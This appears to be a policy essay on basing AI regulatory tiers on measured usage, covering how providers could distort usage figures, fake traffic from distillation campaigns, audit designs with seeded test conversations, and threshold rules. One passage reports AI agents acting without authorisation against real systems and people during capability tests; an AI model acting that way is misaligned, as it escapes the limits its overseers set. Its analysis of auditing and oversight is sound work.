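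Vague requests would mostly be classified as "Cannot tell". If the law counts those answers as "No", employers can lower the figure by giving less detail in their requests. Counting them as "Yes" would penalize the provider when its customers are evasive.

### French firms and Volkswagen

In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a sharp fall in the number of firms at that size, using French data from 1995 to 2007. The paper estimated that the laws cost a firm about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, so a fairly modest burden was enough to produce a visible cluster of firms just below the threshold. It put the cost to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages are partly rigid, or 1.3% if they can fall freely.

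Some firms in that cluster seem to have stayed small, while others seem to have reported fewer people than they employed. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, two French statisticians, found in 2010 that the drop in the number of firms at 50 employees was much weaker in payroll records than in the headcounts that firms gave on tax returns.

A chatbot with a share of 0.49% would be ambiguous in the same way, and harder to judge. Economists could see the French cluster only by comparing thousands of firms, but there are few large chatbot providers, so an authority would have to check each one separately.

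A company that can recognise a test can cheat on it, as Volkswagen did. Its diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the full emission controls only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The deception came to light after researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

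A provider that draws its own sample, runs its own classifier and reports the result could distort its usage figures much more easily than Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, since Volkswagen had to engineer a car that would pass someone else's test.

### Artificial traffic

Other people might want the figure to go up. The software firm's screening product is already classed as high-risk, and it competes with a chatbot that may not have the duties that come with that status. The firm would gain if the chatbot crossed the threshold, and so might activists who want stricter rules for AI in hiring.

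If the chatbot's true share is 0.05%, as in the original example, about 45,000 fake rankings a month would raise it to 0.5%:

(5,000 + 45,226) / (10,000,000 + 45,226) ≈ 0.5%

Traffic on this scale already exists. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) describes covert campaigns to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. These campaigns often use networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) counted over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 such accounts and attributed them to three Chinese AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. That campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that rate, 45,000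 single-reply rankings would take about 22 minutes.

The companies behind these campaigns wanted Claude's answers, and no public evidence shows that anyone has faked traffic to change a regulatory figure. Anthropic detected the campaigns it describes, but an attacker who wanted only to inflate a count would need far less traffic and might be harder to notice.

Anthropic reported in October that its new defences had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The company was referring to the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted, which are the text a model produces while working towards an answer, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Artificial requests may not have fallen as much, because a request that yields nothing useful to a distiller still appears in the usage logs.

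Counting users would make the figures harder to inflate. If 500 of the chatbot's 2 million users use it to rank applicants, an attacker would need about 9,500 more accounts to raise that share to 0.5%. That is more accounts than Alibaba used at its peak, though well below the 24,000 in the February report.

A provider could exclude fraudulent accounts from its usage figures, but those accounts can include real use. Anthropic found that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's replies to the customers as Kimi's. If one of those customers was choosing between job applicants, Claude influenced the choice. Xiaomi, by contrast, replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude to produce training data. Any ranking of applicants in those conversations would duplicate one that had already taken place elsewhere.

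Letting the provider decide which accounts are fake gives it another way to lower its figure. It could be required to report the share with and without the accounts it excludes, and to let an auditor inspect those accounts.

Random sampling makes it hard to plant conversations aimed at one person, but it does not stop fake traffic from distorting a measured share. If fake rankings make up 0.45% of all traffic, they will make up about 0.45% of a random sample. It is more useful to keep companies from knowing which days will be measured, so a regulator could wait until the reporting period is over and then choose days from it at random.

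### When a lower figure is good news

A provider that stops its chatbot from ranking job applicants lowers its measured share of high-risk use, and the law should reward it for that. But the figure alone would look much the same if the provider had manipulated it.

| What happens | Measured share | Applicants whom an AI ranks |
|---|---|---|
| The provider removes individual scores from the definition | Falls | No change |
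| Recruiters move to a channel that the law doesn't measure | Falls | No change |
| A recipe app doubles the chatbot's traffic | Halves | No change |
| The chatbot refuses, and managers read the applications themselves | Falls | Falls |
| The chatbot refuses, and managers switch to a competitor | Falls | No change overall |

A provider can't control where its former users go, so it seems fair to credit it for refusing even if they switch to a competitor. The competitor's figure should then rise, and any new duties would fall on the competitor because its model does the ranking.

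The draft question about ranking applicants would not give credit for refusals. It covers only what the user wants, so a chatbot that refused every request would keep the same measured share. The classifier also has to check whether the chatbot supplied a ranking, score or comparison.

Refusals can also lead managers to disguise their requests, and then the reported figure falls more than actual use does. An auditor could test for this by using ordinary accounts to ask the chatbot for rankings, first directly and then with obvious rewordings. If the chatbot refuses to "rank these drivers" but scores the same twelve people one at a time, the authority should not accept the lower figure without further checks.

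### The 2026 pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR

The nearest thing so far to an outside check on usage figures is a pilot in which Anthropic let three research groups study its data: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes these groups were the first outsiders to run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

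Anthropic chose groups that had expertise it lacked and that it already had a relationship with. The partnerships began in February 2026. Each group decided what to study and wrote its own questions, which Anthropic's staff helped put in a form that Clio could handle. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final versions.

Anthropic drew the samples from April and May, ran the analysis on its own servers and paid for it. Its staff read every group description and decided what to share with the researchers, who received group descriptions, counts and percentages but never saw a conversation.

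| Research group | Sample | Subject | Withheld or edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people divide work with Claude | 1.9% of groups, covering 4.28% of conversations |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33% of groups, covering 3.85% of conversations, and all results for one question |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% of groups, covering 2.96% of conversations |

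The percentages refer to answers to open-ended questions. Anthropic removed the Oxford question because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions. It says the only other material it withheld was about how users got around its safeguards, and that it told the researchers why each time.

The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results. Their contracts limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential information and accuracy. Anthropic asked for some corrections to the groups' descriptions of its method, but had no say over their conclusions. It also published the data each group received.

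### What the researchers found

Shao and colleagues at Stanford sorted tasks by how hard they are to undo, who sees the result and how much damage an error could do. They rated 44% of tasks as consequential and another 12% as high-stakes. In legal and financial guidance, about 24% of conversations were high-stakes. People directed the work in 72% of conversations, and about half of all conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer.

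The first of these results also shows how easily a summary can omit the denominator. Anthropic says that over half of Claude conversations involve consequential tasks. The paper's figure is 56% of the conversations that Claude could assess, which excludes the 34% of all conversations that contained no task to assess. As a share of all conversations, consequential and high-stakes work is about 37%. If the legal threshold were 50%, the choice between these figures would decide the model's tier.

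In the Oxford group's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused. Their mix of absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled what a separate study had found in everyday web browsing.

METR compared the time people spent on tasks using different Claude models with Claude's estimates of how long those tasks would have taken without AI. The sample covered periods before and after a model release, and the preliminary results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated.

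The Stanford group checked its questions much less thoroughly. For each question, the researchers labelled ten conversations from the public WildChat collection and compared their labels with those of a Claude model. The two agreed 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the questions until agreement on the sampled conversations reached 100%. Because they fitted the wording to those conversations, the 100% does not measure accuracy on new ones. Even ten correct answers out of ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 69%. A check of this size may be adequate for exploring how people work with AI, but it is far from adequate for measuring a rare use.

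### Why the pilot was not an audit

The researchers could learn a lot while trusting Anthropic, which was the purpose of the pilot, but a regulator would need a check that works even if the company is dishonest. Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that the samples were random and complete, or that the system had run as described. The company also chose the researchers, paid for the computing and made the final decision on what data to release. It left out usage on business plans and through the API, where most high-risk use probably takes place.

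The withheld material is small by the standards of social research but large compared with a rare use. The 4.28% of conversations missing from Stanford's open-ended results is more than 80 times the 0.05% of the invented chatbot's conversations that rank applicants. Evading safeguards has little to do with hiring today, but if a provider blocked rankings, employers who got round the block would be evading safeguards, which is the kind of use Anthropic's policy conceals. Such a policy might not hide all of them, since one category that Shao and colleagues received describes users pressing Claude to overcome its refusals.

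Accounts also differ slightly on what is missing from the data. Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations because they broke its usage policies, while Anthropic says it shared most of the categories that described violations. The difference hardly affects Shao and colleagues' findings, but an auditor measuring a prohibited use would have to resolve it first.

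An outsider with closer access may still be limited in what it can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A usage audit should give the auditor at least those rights. It would probably need fewer redactions, since a competitor would learn little from the number of employers who use the model to rank applicants.

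### Researchers and auditors under the Digital Services Act

The DSA gives outsiders legal rights to data, so they don't have to rely on a company's goodwill. Approved researchers can request internal data from OpenAI under Article 40(4) once the DSA's strictest tier of duties begins to apply to ChatGPT in January 2027. Their work must help detect systemic risks or judge whether OpenAI is reducing them. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries divert readers from news sites. Under Article 40(12), other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can get publicly accessible data from the service's interface. This data is of little use for measuring ChatGPT's use in hiring, because people's conversations are private.

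Researchers are therefore freer to choose what they study than to access the data. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that access is subject to safeguards for proportionality, confidentiality and trade secrets. A company can ask the authority to change a request on some of these grounds, but the authority decides, unlike in Anthropic's pilot, where the company did.

The DSA also requires yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The audited company selects and pays the auditor. To limit the conflict of interest, the auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to report favorably. An authority could instead appoint the auditor and recover the cost through a fee, which is how the Commission already funds its supervisory work.

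It is still unsettled how far these powers apply to ordinary chat, which The Next Web, citing Politico, describes as largely uncovered. Even a full DSA audit only checks whether a company has met its duties, such as assessing risks properly, and doesn't require anyone to estimate how many people use the service for a particular purpose.

### A minimum audit

An auditor checking a usage figure should draw the sample of conversations. The provider would first hand over a numbered list, without the text, of every conversation in the period from every product the law covers. The auditor would then choose numbers at random, and the provider would produce those conversations in a secure room or run the classifier on them under supervision. Because the provider submits the list first, it can't drop awkward conversations after seeing the selection. The auditor can compare the list's length with billing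 records to check for missing traffic.

The classifier also has to stay fixed. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), a study of which occupational tasks AI agents could perform, shows a simple way to ensure this. Before scoring anything, the researchers published a *hash* of their instructions, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Their program will not start its main run if the instructions no longer match the hash.

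A hash of the instructions can't show whether the model following them has changed. That study used two Claude models, and a company could in principle update a model it runs on its own servers. An auditor could avoid this problem by running an open-weight model and publishing a hash of the whole model file. That model might be weaker and make more mistakes, but it would make the same ones next year, apart from changes in the conversations.

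Outsiders can also compare a classifier's labels with records made without a classifier. Anthropic compared labels for Claude Code sessions with automatic logs of file changes, and the logs showed changes in over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. This comparison tests for false positives but doesn't reveal coding sessions that the classifier missed. Using a model for hiring leaves fewer traces to check, though an answer template with fields for "applicant" and "score" would be one. The provider supplies both the labels and the other records, so a match is better evidence against honest mistakes than against fraud.

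Results from seeded test cases are harder to fake. The auditor would open ordinary accounts, including business ones, and send requests whose correct labels it knows. Some would ask the model to rank job applicants, and others would be near misses, such as a driver asking for help with a CV. Volunteers could supply real CVs, because the draft question excludes invented applicants. The auditor would then check whether these conversations appear in the provider's list and how the classifier labelled them. The test conversations must also be excluded from the final count.

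Suppose a provider secretly leaves a fraction f of its hiring conversations out of the list, and the auditor has seeded n of them. The chance that every seeded conversation still appears is

(1 − f)^n

An auditor can send test conversations, called seeds, from its own accounts and check whether the provider counts them. If the provider hides 10% of such conversations, it has about a 0.5% chance of going undetected with 50 seeds. If it hides 5%, the chance is about 8%. Seeds are also nearly the only check that works under zero data retention, because no text is kept to sample. The auditor can afterwards ask for the "Yes" or "No" answers saved for its own accounts.

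This method fails if the provider can recognise the seeds, as Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test. Fifty new accounts that each rank twelve drivers on the same morning would be easy to spot. The auditor would need to vary the requests and use older accounts with a history of ordinary use, which takes months. Seeds also cover only the cases the auditor thought of, so people still have to label some real conversations to find out how often the classifier is right.

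To deter cheating, a fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed what the provider gains. Suppose the higher tier costs a company €5 million a year and an audit catches a false report one time in five. The fine would then have to exceed €25 million. The AI Act's maximum for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms. That maximum reaches €25 million only for a company with a turnover of at least €2.5 billion. Moving a smaller company into the higher tier for several years might deter it more than the fine.

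The penalties should apply to hidden records, altered samples and knowingly false figures, but not to estimates that turn out to be wrong when the provider disclosed its method. If providers risked a fine for every honest error, they would have another reason to measure as little as possible.

### A duty to measure, or a safe harbour for those who do

An audit can check a figure only if someone has produced one, so a provider could avoid obligations by choosing not to measure. A duty to measure would prevent this. Every large provider would have to answer a short public list of questions at regular intervals, whether or not it expected to find anything. The largest companies could probably do this without much trouble, since Anthropic already samples conversations every day and automated classification is inexpensive.

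The duty can force a company to run a classifier, but it is much harder to make the company look for uses that the law doesn't list. A reluctant provider would answer the listed questions with the minimum sample and never examine unusual conversations outside them, where a new high-risk use might first appear. The duty could also require companies to keep text that they would otherwise delete. If it applied only to providers above a certain size, some might report being just under it, as French firms do when they report 49 employees to stay below a threshold of 50.

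Under a safe harbour, a provider that measured its usage, reported what it found and fixed any problem by a deadline would not be fined for having been in the wrong tier until then, so the risk of a fine would not deter it from measuring. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar policy for pollution. A company that discovers a violation through its own audit, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days, can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though the agency may still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules.

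That policy excludes violations that a company discovers through monitoring required by law. If a usage law required companies to measure usage and copied the policy unchanged, it would protect almost none of them. The law would have to extend the protection to compulsory measurements, at least the first time a problem appeared.

Companies with the most to hide can ignore a safe harbour, and it can protect a provider better than it protects applicants. The invented chatbot's maker might report 60,000 rankings in March, promise changes by September and escape a fine, while employers went on using the chatbot to reject people all summer. The safe harbour should therefore cover only fines for past conduct. The new tier's duties should still apply from the deadline, and a rejected driver should still be able to sue.

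For large providers, a duty to measure seems the better starting point, because it does not rely on volunteers. The safe harbour could then cover anything they find by choosing to look beyond the compulsory questions. Small providers could have the safe harbour without the duty. Some would choose not to look, and an authority would learn about high-risk use of those providers' products only from complaints, competitors or the employers themselves.

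## How a measured use distribution could decide obligations

Even an accurate, audited usage figure has no legal effect until a law attaches duties to it. Legislators would have to choose a formula that turns the figure into a tier, and different formulas can produce opposite results for the same two models.

### Four rules and two invented models

Suppose Model A handles 800 million conversations a month, and people use it to rank job applicants in 0.1% of them, or 800,000. Model B handles 2 million a month, and people use it to rank applicants in 20% of them, or 400,000. Both models and the thresholds below are hypothetical.

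| Rule | Threshold | Model A | Model B | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any high-risk use | One ranking | In the tier | In the tier | Not looking for rankings |
| Share of activity | 0.5% of conversations | Out | In the tier | Adding unrelated traffic |
| Absolute number | 500,000 rankings a month | In the tier | Out | Staying small, or splitting one model into several |
| Sum weighted by severity | 1 million points a month | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Lobbying over the weights |

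The any-use rule would cover practically every general-purpose model, because someone will eventually use it to rank CVs. It also gives a provider no reason to reduce the number of CV rankings from 800,000 to 8,000, since the model stays in the tier either way.

The share rule covers Model B but not Model A, although people use A for twice as many rankings. If A's provider bought B and moved B's customers to A, the combined share would be 1.2 million out of 802 million, or 0.15%. B's rankings would then fall outside the tier, even though employers would be choosing staff the same way as before.

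The number rule tracks the harm more closely, because each ranking can deprive somebody of an interview. But it leaves out Model B, which is used mostly for hiring. It also gives A's provider a reason to offer two versions with 400,000 rankings each, so the law would have to add up the rankings from all of a provider's versions.

A weighted sum allows for some uses being worse than others. If n_k is the number of conversations in use k and w_k is the weight the law gives that use, the score is

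S = Σ w_k × n_k

Suppose public authorities also assess claims for housing benefit with both models, in 20,000 conversations a month on A and 150,000 on B. If a ranking has a weight of 1, the result depends on the weight of a benefit assessment:

| Weight of a benefit assessment | Model A's score | Model B's score | In the tier at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 820,000 | 550,000 | Neither |
| 5 | 900,000 | 1,150,000 | B |
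| 12 | 1,040,000 | 2,200,000 | Both |

No measurement can show whether the right weight is 5 or 12. Levy and Perl treat the choice of an acceptable level of risk as a value judgement for a public authority. Their model is aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion working hours. But aviation authorities have an easier task because they are mostly trying to prevent crashes, while an AI regulator would have to compare harms such as a lost interview and a wrongly refused home, which have no obvious common unit.

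*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at the governor's request, recommends choosing a threshold that fits the regulation's purpose. It adds that a model's impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount. For hiring, that suggests using two of the rules together. A system could enter the tier if it passed 500,000 rankings a month, or if rankings exceeded 0.5% of its conversations and numbered at least a few thousand. The number of rankings would track the amount of harm, and their share would be evidence of what the system is for. Together the rules cover both A and B, and merging them would no longer help.

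### Before release and after it

None of these rules works on the day a model is released, because nobody has used it yet. The California report calls this the problem of *determination time*. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts and test capabilities once it ends, but can learn the model's impact only after deployment.

Developers need to know about some duties before they train a model, when no usage data exists yet. The report gives the example of rules on training data, which a developer can hardly follow if it learns only after release that they apply. For hiring, a provider could start monitoring, write instructions for recruiters and test for bias at any time, but it could not choose more balanced training data without training the model again.

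A law could therefore assign a provisional tier at launch, based on the provider's stated purpose. If the model replaces an older one, it could inherit the older model's tier until it has its own usage record. Otherwise a provider that released a new version every few months might never complete a measurement period. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) similarly suggests that regulators should be able to lift compute-based precautions that prove unnecessary.

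When a law is new, regulators don't yet know what normal usage looks like. Röttger and colleagues propose starting the reporting of user numbers several months before setting the exact thresholds. The same approach would suit use distributions, since 0.5% and 500,000 are guesses until someone measures a range of models.

Use also shifts after release. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act rests on a tacit assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is on the market, and that this assumption does not hold for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. For example, an office agent that only sorted email in spring might be screening job applicants by autumn.

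If the tier followed each month's figure, a model near the threshold could keep moving in and out of it. Suppose the threshold is 500,000 rankings a month, and a model's totals over six months are 480,000, 530,000, 490,000, 520,000, 470,000 and 540,000. The model would enter or leave the tier every month, and no company could set up and dismantle a quality-management system that often.

A six-month average helps, but the model could still move in and out of the tier. The average here is 505,000, which puts the model in the tier. If the figures for the next two months were 460,000 and 490,000, the average would fall to 495,000 and the model would leave again.

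The DSA handles this by making a tier slower to leave than to enter. According to the text of Article 33 in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the European Commission revokes a designation only if a service stays below 45 million monthly users for an uninterrupted year. An AI law could add a lower threshold for leaving, such as 400,000 rankings. The gap between the two thresholds should be wider than the measurement's margin of error, so that chance alone doesn't move a model across both.

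This stability can be unfair. Two models with 450,000 rankings a month each might be treated differently purely because of their histories, with one in the tier and the other outside it. That seems acceptable if the provider of the model in the tier knows how to get it out.

Averaging also delays protection. If a model went from no rankings to 800,000 a month, its six-month average would pass 500,000 only after four months. If the provider then had four months to comply, as under the DSA, employers would have made 6.4 million rankings before the duties applied. If a fast-entry rule required only a single month above 750,000, the duties would apply after five months and 4 million rankings.

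### When one conversation is enough

A more basic objection is that some harms are so severe that their frequency hardly matters. If a model helped one person make a biological weapon, that would be one conversation in 800 million, and no share or count would reveal the danger in time.

A severity weight doesn't solve this. The weight would have to be about a million points for a single such conversation to put a model in the tier. A single false alarm would then have the same effect, and classifiers produce many false alarms. Even a correct result would come too late, because stopping the deployment cannot undo the damage. Heim and Koessler make this point about any measure of harm that has already occurred.

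Some dangers arise before a model has any ordinary users. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite accounts from July 2026 of AI agents acting without authorisation against real systems and people during capability tests. The UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Someone could also steal a model before its release, and a developer could use it internally without ever selling it.

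The amount of use does matter for rare harms, but the use distribution adds little. If each conversation has a probability p of leading to a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a billion, the monthly chance is about 55% for Model A and 0.2% for Model B. Capability testing is the better way to estimate p, and n is the total traffic. Neither requires knowing what share of people use the model to rank job applicants.

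### Compute, capabilities, companies and uses

Heim and Koessler prefer training compute as a first filter for large-scale risks. It is easy to calculate, outsiders such as data-centre operators can verify it, and a developer who reduces it to avoid the rules usually gets a weaker model. They would require closer testing of models above the threshold and use the results to inform the choice of safeguards, rather than base that choice on compute alone. LawAI, a legal research institute, also supports compute as an initial filter, complemented by capability tests.

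In a preliminary comparison of possible metrics, Heim and Koessler rate the number of users and the model's applications as closely related to some risks and weakly related to others. They suggest combining compute with user numbers to identify the most widely used models. They also rate user numbers as hard to manipulate, which is plausible for a count of accounts but less plausible for the share of conversations in one legal category.

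Compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. Its training compute almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in the Californian bill they examine. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts much of the criticism but says legislators still use compute mainly because it lets them identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, easily if imperfectly.

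Capability thresholds measure danger more directly, and many AI companies have adopted them voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies and describes thresholds for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. But testers find it hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a legal trigger based on dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for them. A tier based on measured use would likewise discourage developers from measuring how their models are used.

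Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the company. Their illustrative wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A company's budget changes more slowly than its models, and some risks don't come from any one model. For example, a developer might fail to protect an important algorithm from spies, or to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems.

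California already uses a company's size in this way. Its frontier AI law defines a "large frontier developer" as one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. But the California report cautions against general measures of company size, because a fairly small firm such as DeepSeek can build an influential model, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would exclude the huge firm but might still miss the small one.

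Another group wants rules on uses alone. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* argues that rules on building models favour large companies and that past laws regulated browsers and websites, not the protocols beneath them. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has a stake in the outcome. Ion Stoica's *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) argues that regulators should judge what AI does in practice, with obligations that scale with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure. Stoica is a Berkeley professor who co-founded several AI and data companies.

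Legislators mostly seem to agree with this group. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States or China, address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* reports that most state AI bills in the United States do not regulate how companies build AI systems.

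A rule on uses, however, differs from a tier based on measured use. A law that regulates hiring decisions applies to an employer the first time it ranks applicants, regardless of how many others do so. A measured tier depends on the combined use of thousands of employers and may impose duties on the company whose model they used. People who want to spare developers might therefore accept a law on AI in hiring and still oppose a measured tier. Stoica's proposal comes closest to supporting a measured tier, but he also thinks regulation should go no further than conduct that would be illegal for a human. Ranking applicants is legal, so it is hard to see which obligations would remain for a measured tier to scale.

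Rules on uses can also cover much more than intended. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments from developers, distributors and users of AI in decisions such as hiring, exempting only small-business users. The bill defined a decision so broadly that advertising a job on social media might have counted, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advert. A classifier with an equally broad definition could multiply the measured share of hiring use, even if it found no more cases of AI ranking candidates.

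The best reply to the objection about rare catastrophes is that these triggers mostly suit different harms. Röttger and colleagues contrast risks from frontier capabilities, which may be catastrophic but have a disputed probability, with risks from wide use, which are less severe but almost certainly occurring already. The common harms to individuals include those from ranking job applicants, making credit decisions and assessing benefit claims.

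| Trigger | Who argues for it or uses it | When it is known | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Heim and Koessler | Before training | Choosing which models to test |
| Dangerous capabilities | AI companies, in their safety policies | After training | Rare, catastrophic misuse |
| Spending on AI research | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Every year | Security and internal use at large developers |
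| A regulated act, such as hiring | a16z | When somebody does it | Holding the user to account |
| Measured use | Stoica comes closest | Months after release | Common harms spread over many users |

A law could use several of these triggers at once. Model A might need testing for its ability to help with cyberattacks because of its compute, and for bias in hiring because of its 800,000 rankings. A low share of high-risk use should never exempt a model from the first kind of test.

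### Who carries the duties

A use distribution can show that people use a model to rank job applicants, but not who should have obligations as a result. Suppose Model A produces 500,000 rankings in its maker's own chatbot and 300,000 in products other firms built on it, and thousands of employers act on the results.

Putting all of Model A in the high-risk tier would be a poor answer, because 99.9% of its conversations have nothing to do with hiring. A firm that runs a recipe app on the model would then depend on a "high-risk" product. Instead, the measured hiring use should trigger duties for that use, and each duty should go to whoever can carry it out.

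Knowledge about an AI system is spread over several roles, so Piorkowski and colleagues want the people who know each part best to identify its risks. Once someone has identified a model's own risks, others can reuse the findings for each new product.

| Duty in the hiring example | Who should carry it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether the model scores equally good applicants differently by sex or ethnic origin | Model provider | It can test once for every product built on the model |
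| Limit what the ranking feature does, explain its weaknesses and keep records | System provider | It designs the interface and writes the instructions |
| Check rankings, inform applicants and handle complaints | Deployer | It makes the decision and knows who was rejected |

The deployer's share of the obligations cannot be moved to another party, because the same system can behave very differently in two workplaces. Gardhouse and colleagues describe experiments in which Claude ran office vending machines. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A use distribution would count both deployments as the same use. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly recommends regulating the entire chain of risk for a use, not only the AI system.

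Dividing duties among several companies risks what Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many hands" problem. When each company controls only a part, obligations that rely on them to inform one another may leave nobody responsible for the whole. The law would need a default for duties that no one else had taken on. These could fall to the provider of the system in which the ranking took place, since that company can at least change the product.

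This would improve on the haulage company's current position, since it may now take on a provider's duties even though it cannot test the model for bias. Once usage data show that employers use the chatbot to rank applicants 500,000 times a month, there is a strong case for giving the technical duties to the chatbot's maker. The haulage company would keep the duties it can perform, such as reading applications before rejecting anyone.

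The duty to report usage can fall on yet another company. Röttger and colleagues would require reports from whoever makes a model available to users, which might be a hosting company. They would exempt companies with few users and expect the cutoff to be in the thousands of users, which would leave hundreds of companies reporting. The California report also favours collecting data from companies that host models, partly to cover open-weight models.

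### A small provider that forbade the use

Suppose a firm with twelve employees sells a writing assistant and states in all its documentation that customers may not use it for hiring. Customers have 2 million conversations with it a month and rank job applicants in 20,000 of them, or 1%. That share is above the 0.5% threshold, so the firm would enter the tier because customers broke its rules.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argues that a model's creator cannot prevent every harmful use, just as the developer of a web browser or a calculator cannot. He expects that if creators were liable for such uses, only large companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to build general tools.

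This argument is strong for a firm that publishes a model for download, because the firm can neither see the rankings nor stop them. It is weaker for a firm that hosts its own assistant, because the assistant produces the ranking on the firm's servers and the firm can change how it responds, whereas a browser only displays a ranking that somebody else has made.

It seems fair to hold the small firm responsible for what it does after learning of the rankings, but not for the rankings themselves. An authority could give it notice and, say, three months to make the assistant refuse direct requests to rank or score applicants. If the share then fell below the threshold and an auditor found that the assistant also refused simple rewordings of those requests, the firm would stay out of the tier. The employers who had broken the firm's rules would be responsible for their own decisions.

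Only firms whose prohibition is believable should get the notice period. If customers ranked job applicants in 20% of conversations, as with Model B, hiring would be a large part of the firm's business even if its terms prohibited it. The firm would probably lose customers by blocking this use, and its tier should reflect that.

Small size could also justify lighter paperwork. American law has many such exemptions. The California report mentions one that partly frees businesses with up to ten employees from keeping logs of work injuries. These businesses must still avoid injuring their workers. Similarly, a small AI provider could be allowed to keep simpler records but would still not be allowed to ignore 20,000 rankings.

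### Replace, presume, review or inspect

Replacing stated purpose with measured use would fail even if the only problem were that duties would begin too late. A firm could launch a product that openly ranks job applicants and have no high-risk duties until enough recruiters had bought it, whereas a rule based on stated purpose would cover the product from its first day.

A *presumption*, like the AI Act's for compute, works better for large, established systems. If Model A's six-month average passed 500,000 rankings, the law would presume that hiring was among its uses. Its provider could rebut this, for instance by showing that the chatbot now refuses such requests. The presumption could only add to, not reduce, the duties that follow from stated purpose, so a low figure wouldn't remove an openly advertised hiring tool from the tier.

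Providers would have a strong reason to dispute the figures, so a presumption needs independent audits first. The California report warns that when New York let companies decide for themselves whether an AI law applied to them, many took no action. The same could happen if a company's own unaudited figure triggered the presumption.

A *review* requires less from the data, because a person looks at the rest of the evidence before anything changes. It therefore suits small providers, figures close to the threshold and new uses. Its weakness is delay, as the eleven-month wait for ChatGPT's designation showed. A law would need to set a deadline for each review, and many alerts could still overwhelm a small authority.

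Usage data could also help authorities decide where to inspect, a fourth role that doesn't require a threshold. Suppose an authority can inspect 200 employers a year, and 3% of all employers rank applicants with a general chatbot. Random inspections would find about six of these employers. If usage data showed that the practice was concentrated in a few industries where 25% of employers do it, 200 inspections there would find about 50. The authority would need figures only for whole industries, so it would not have to trace any conversation to a particular company.

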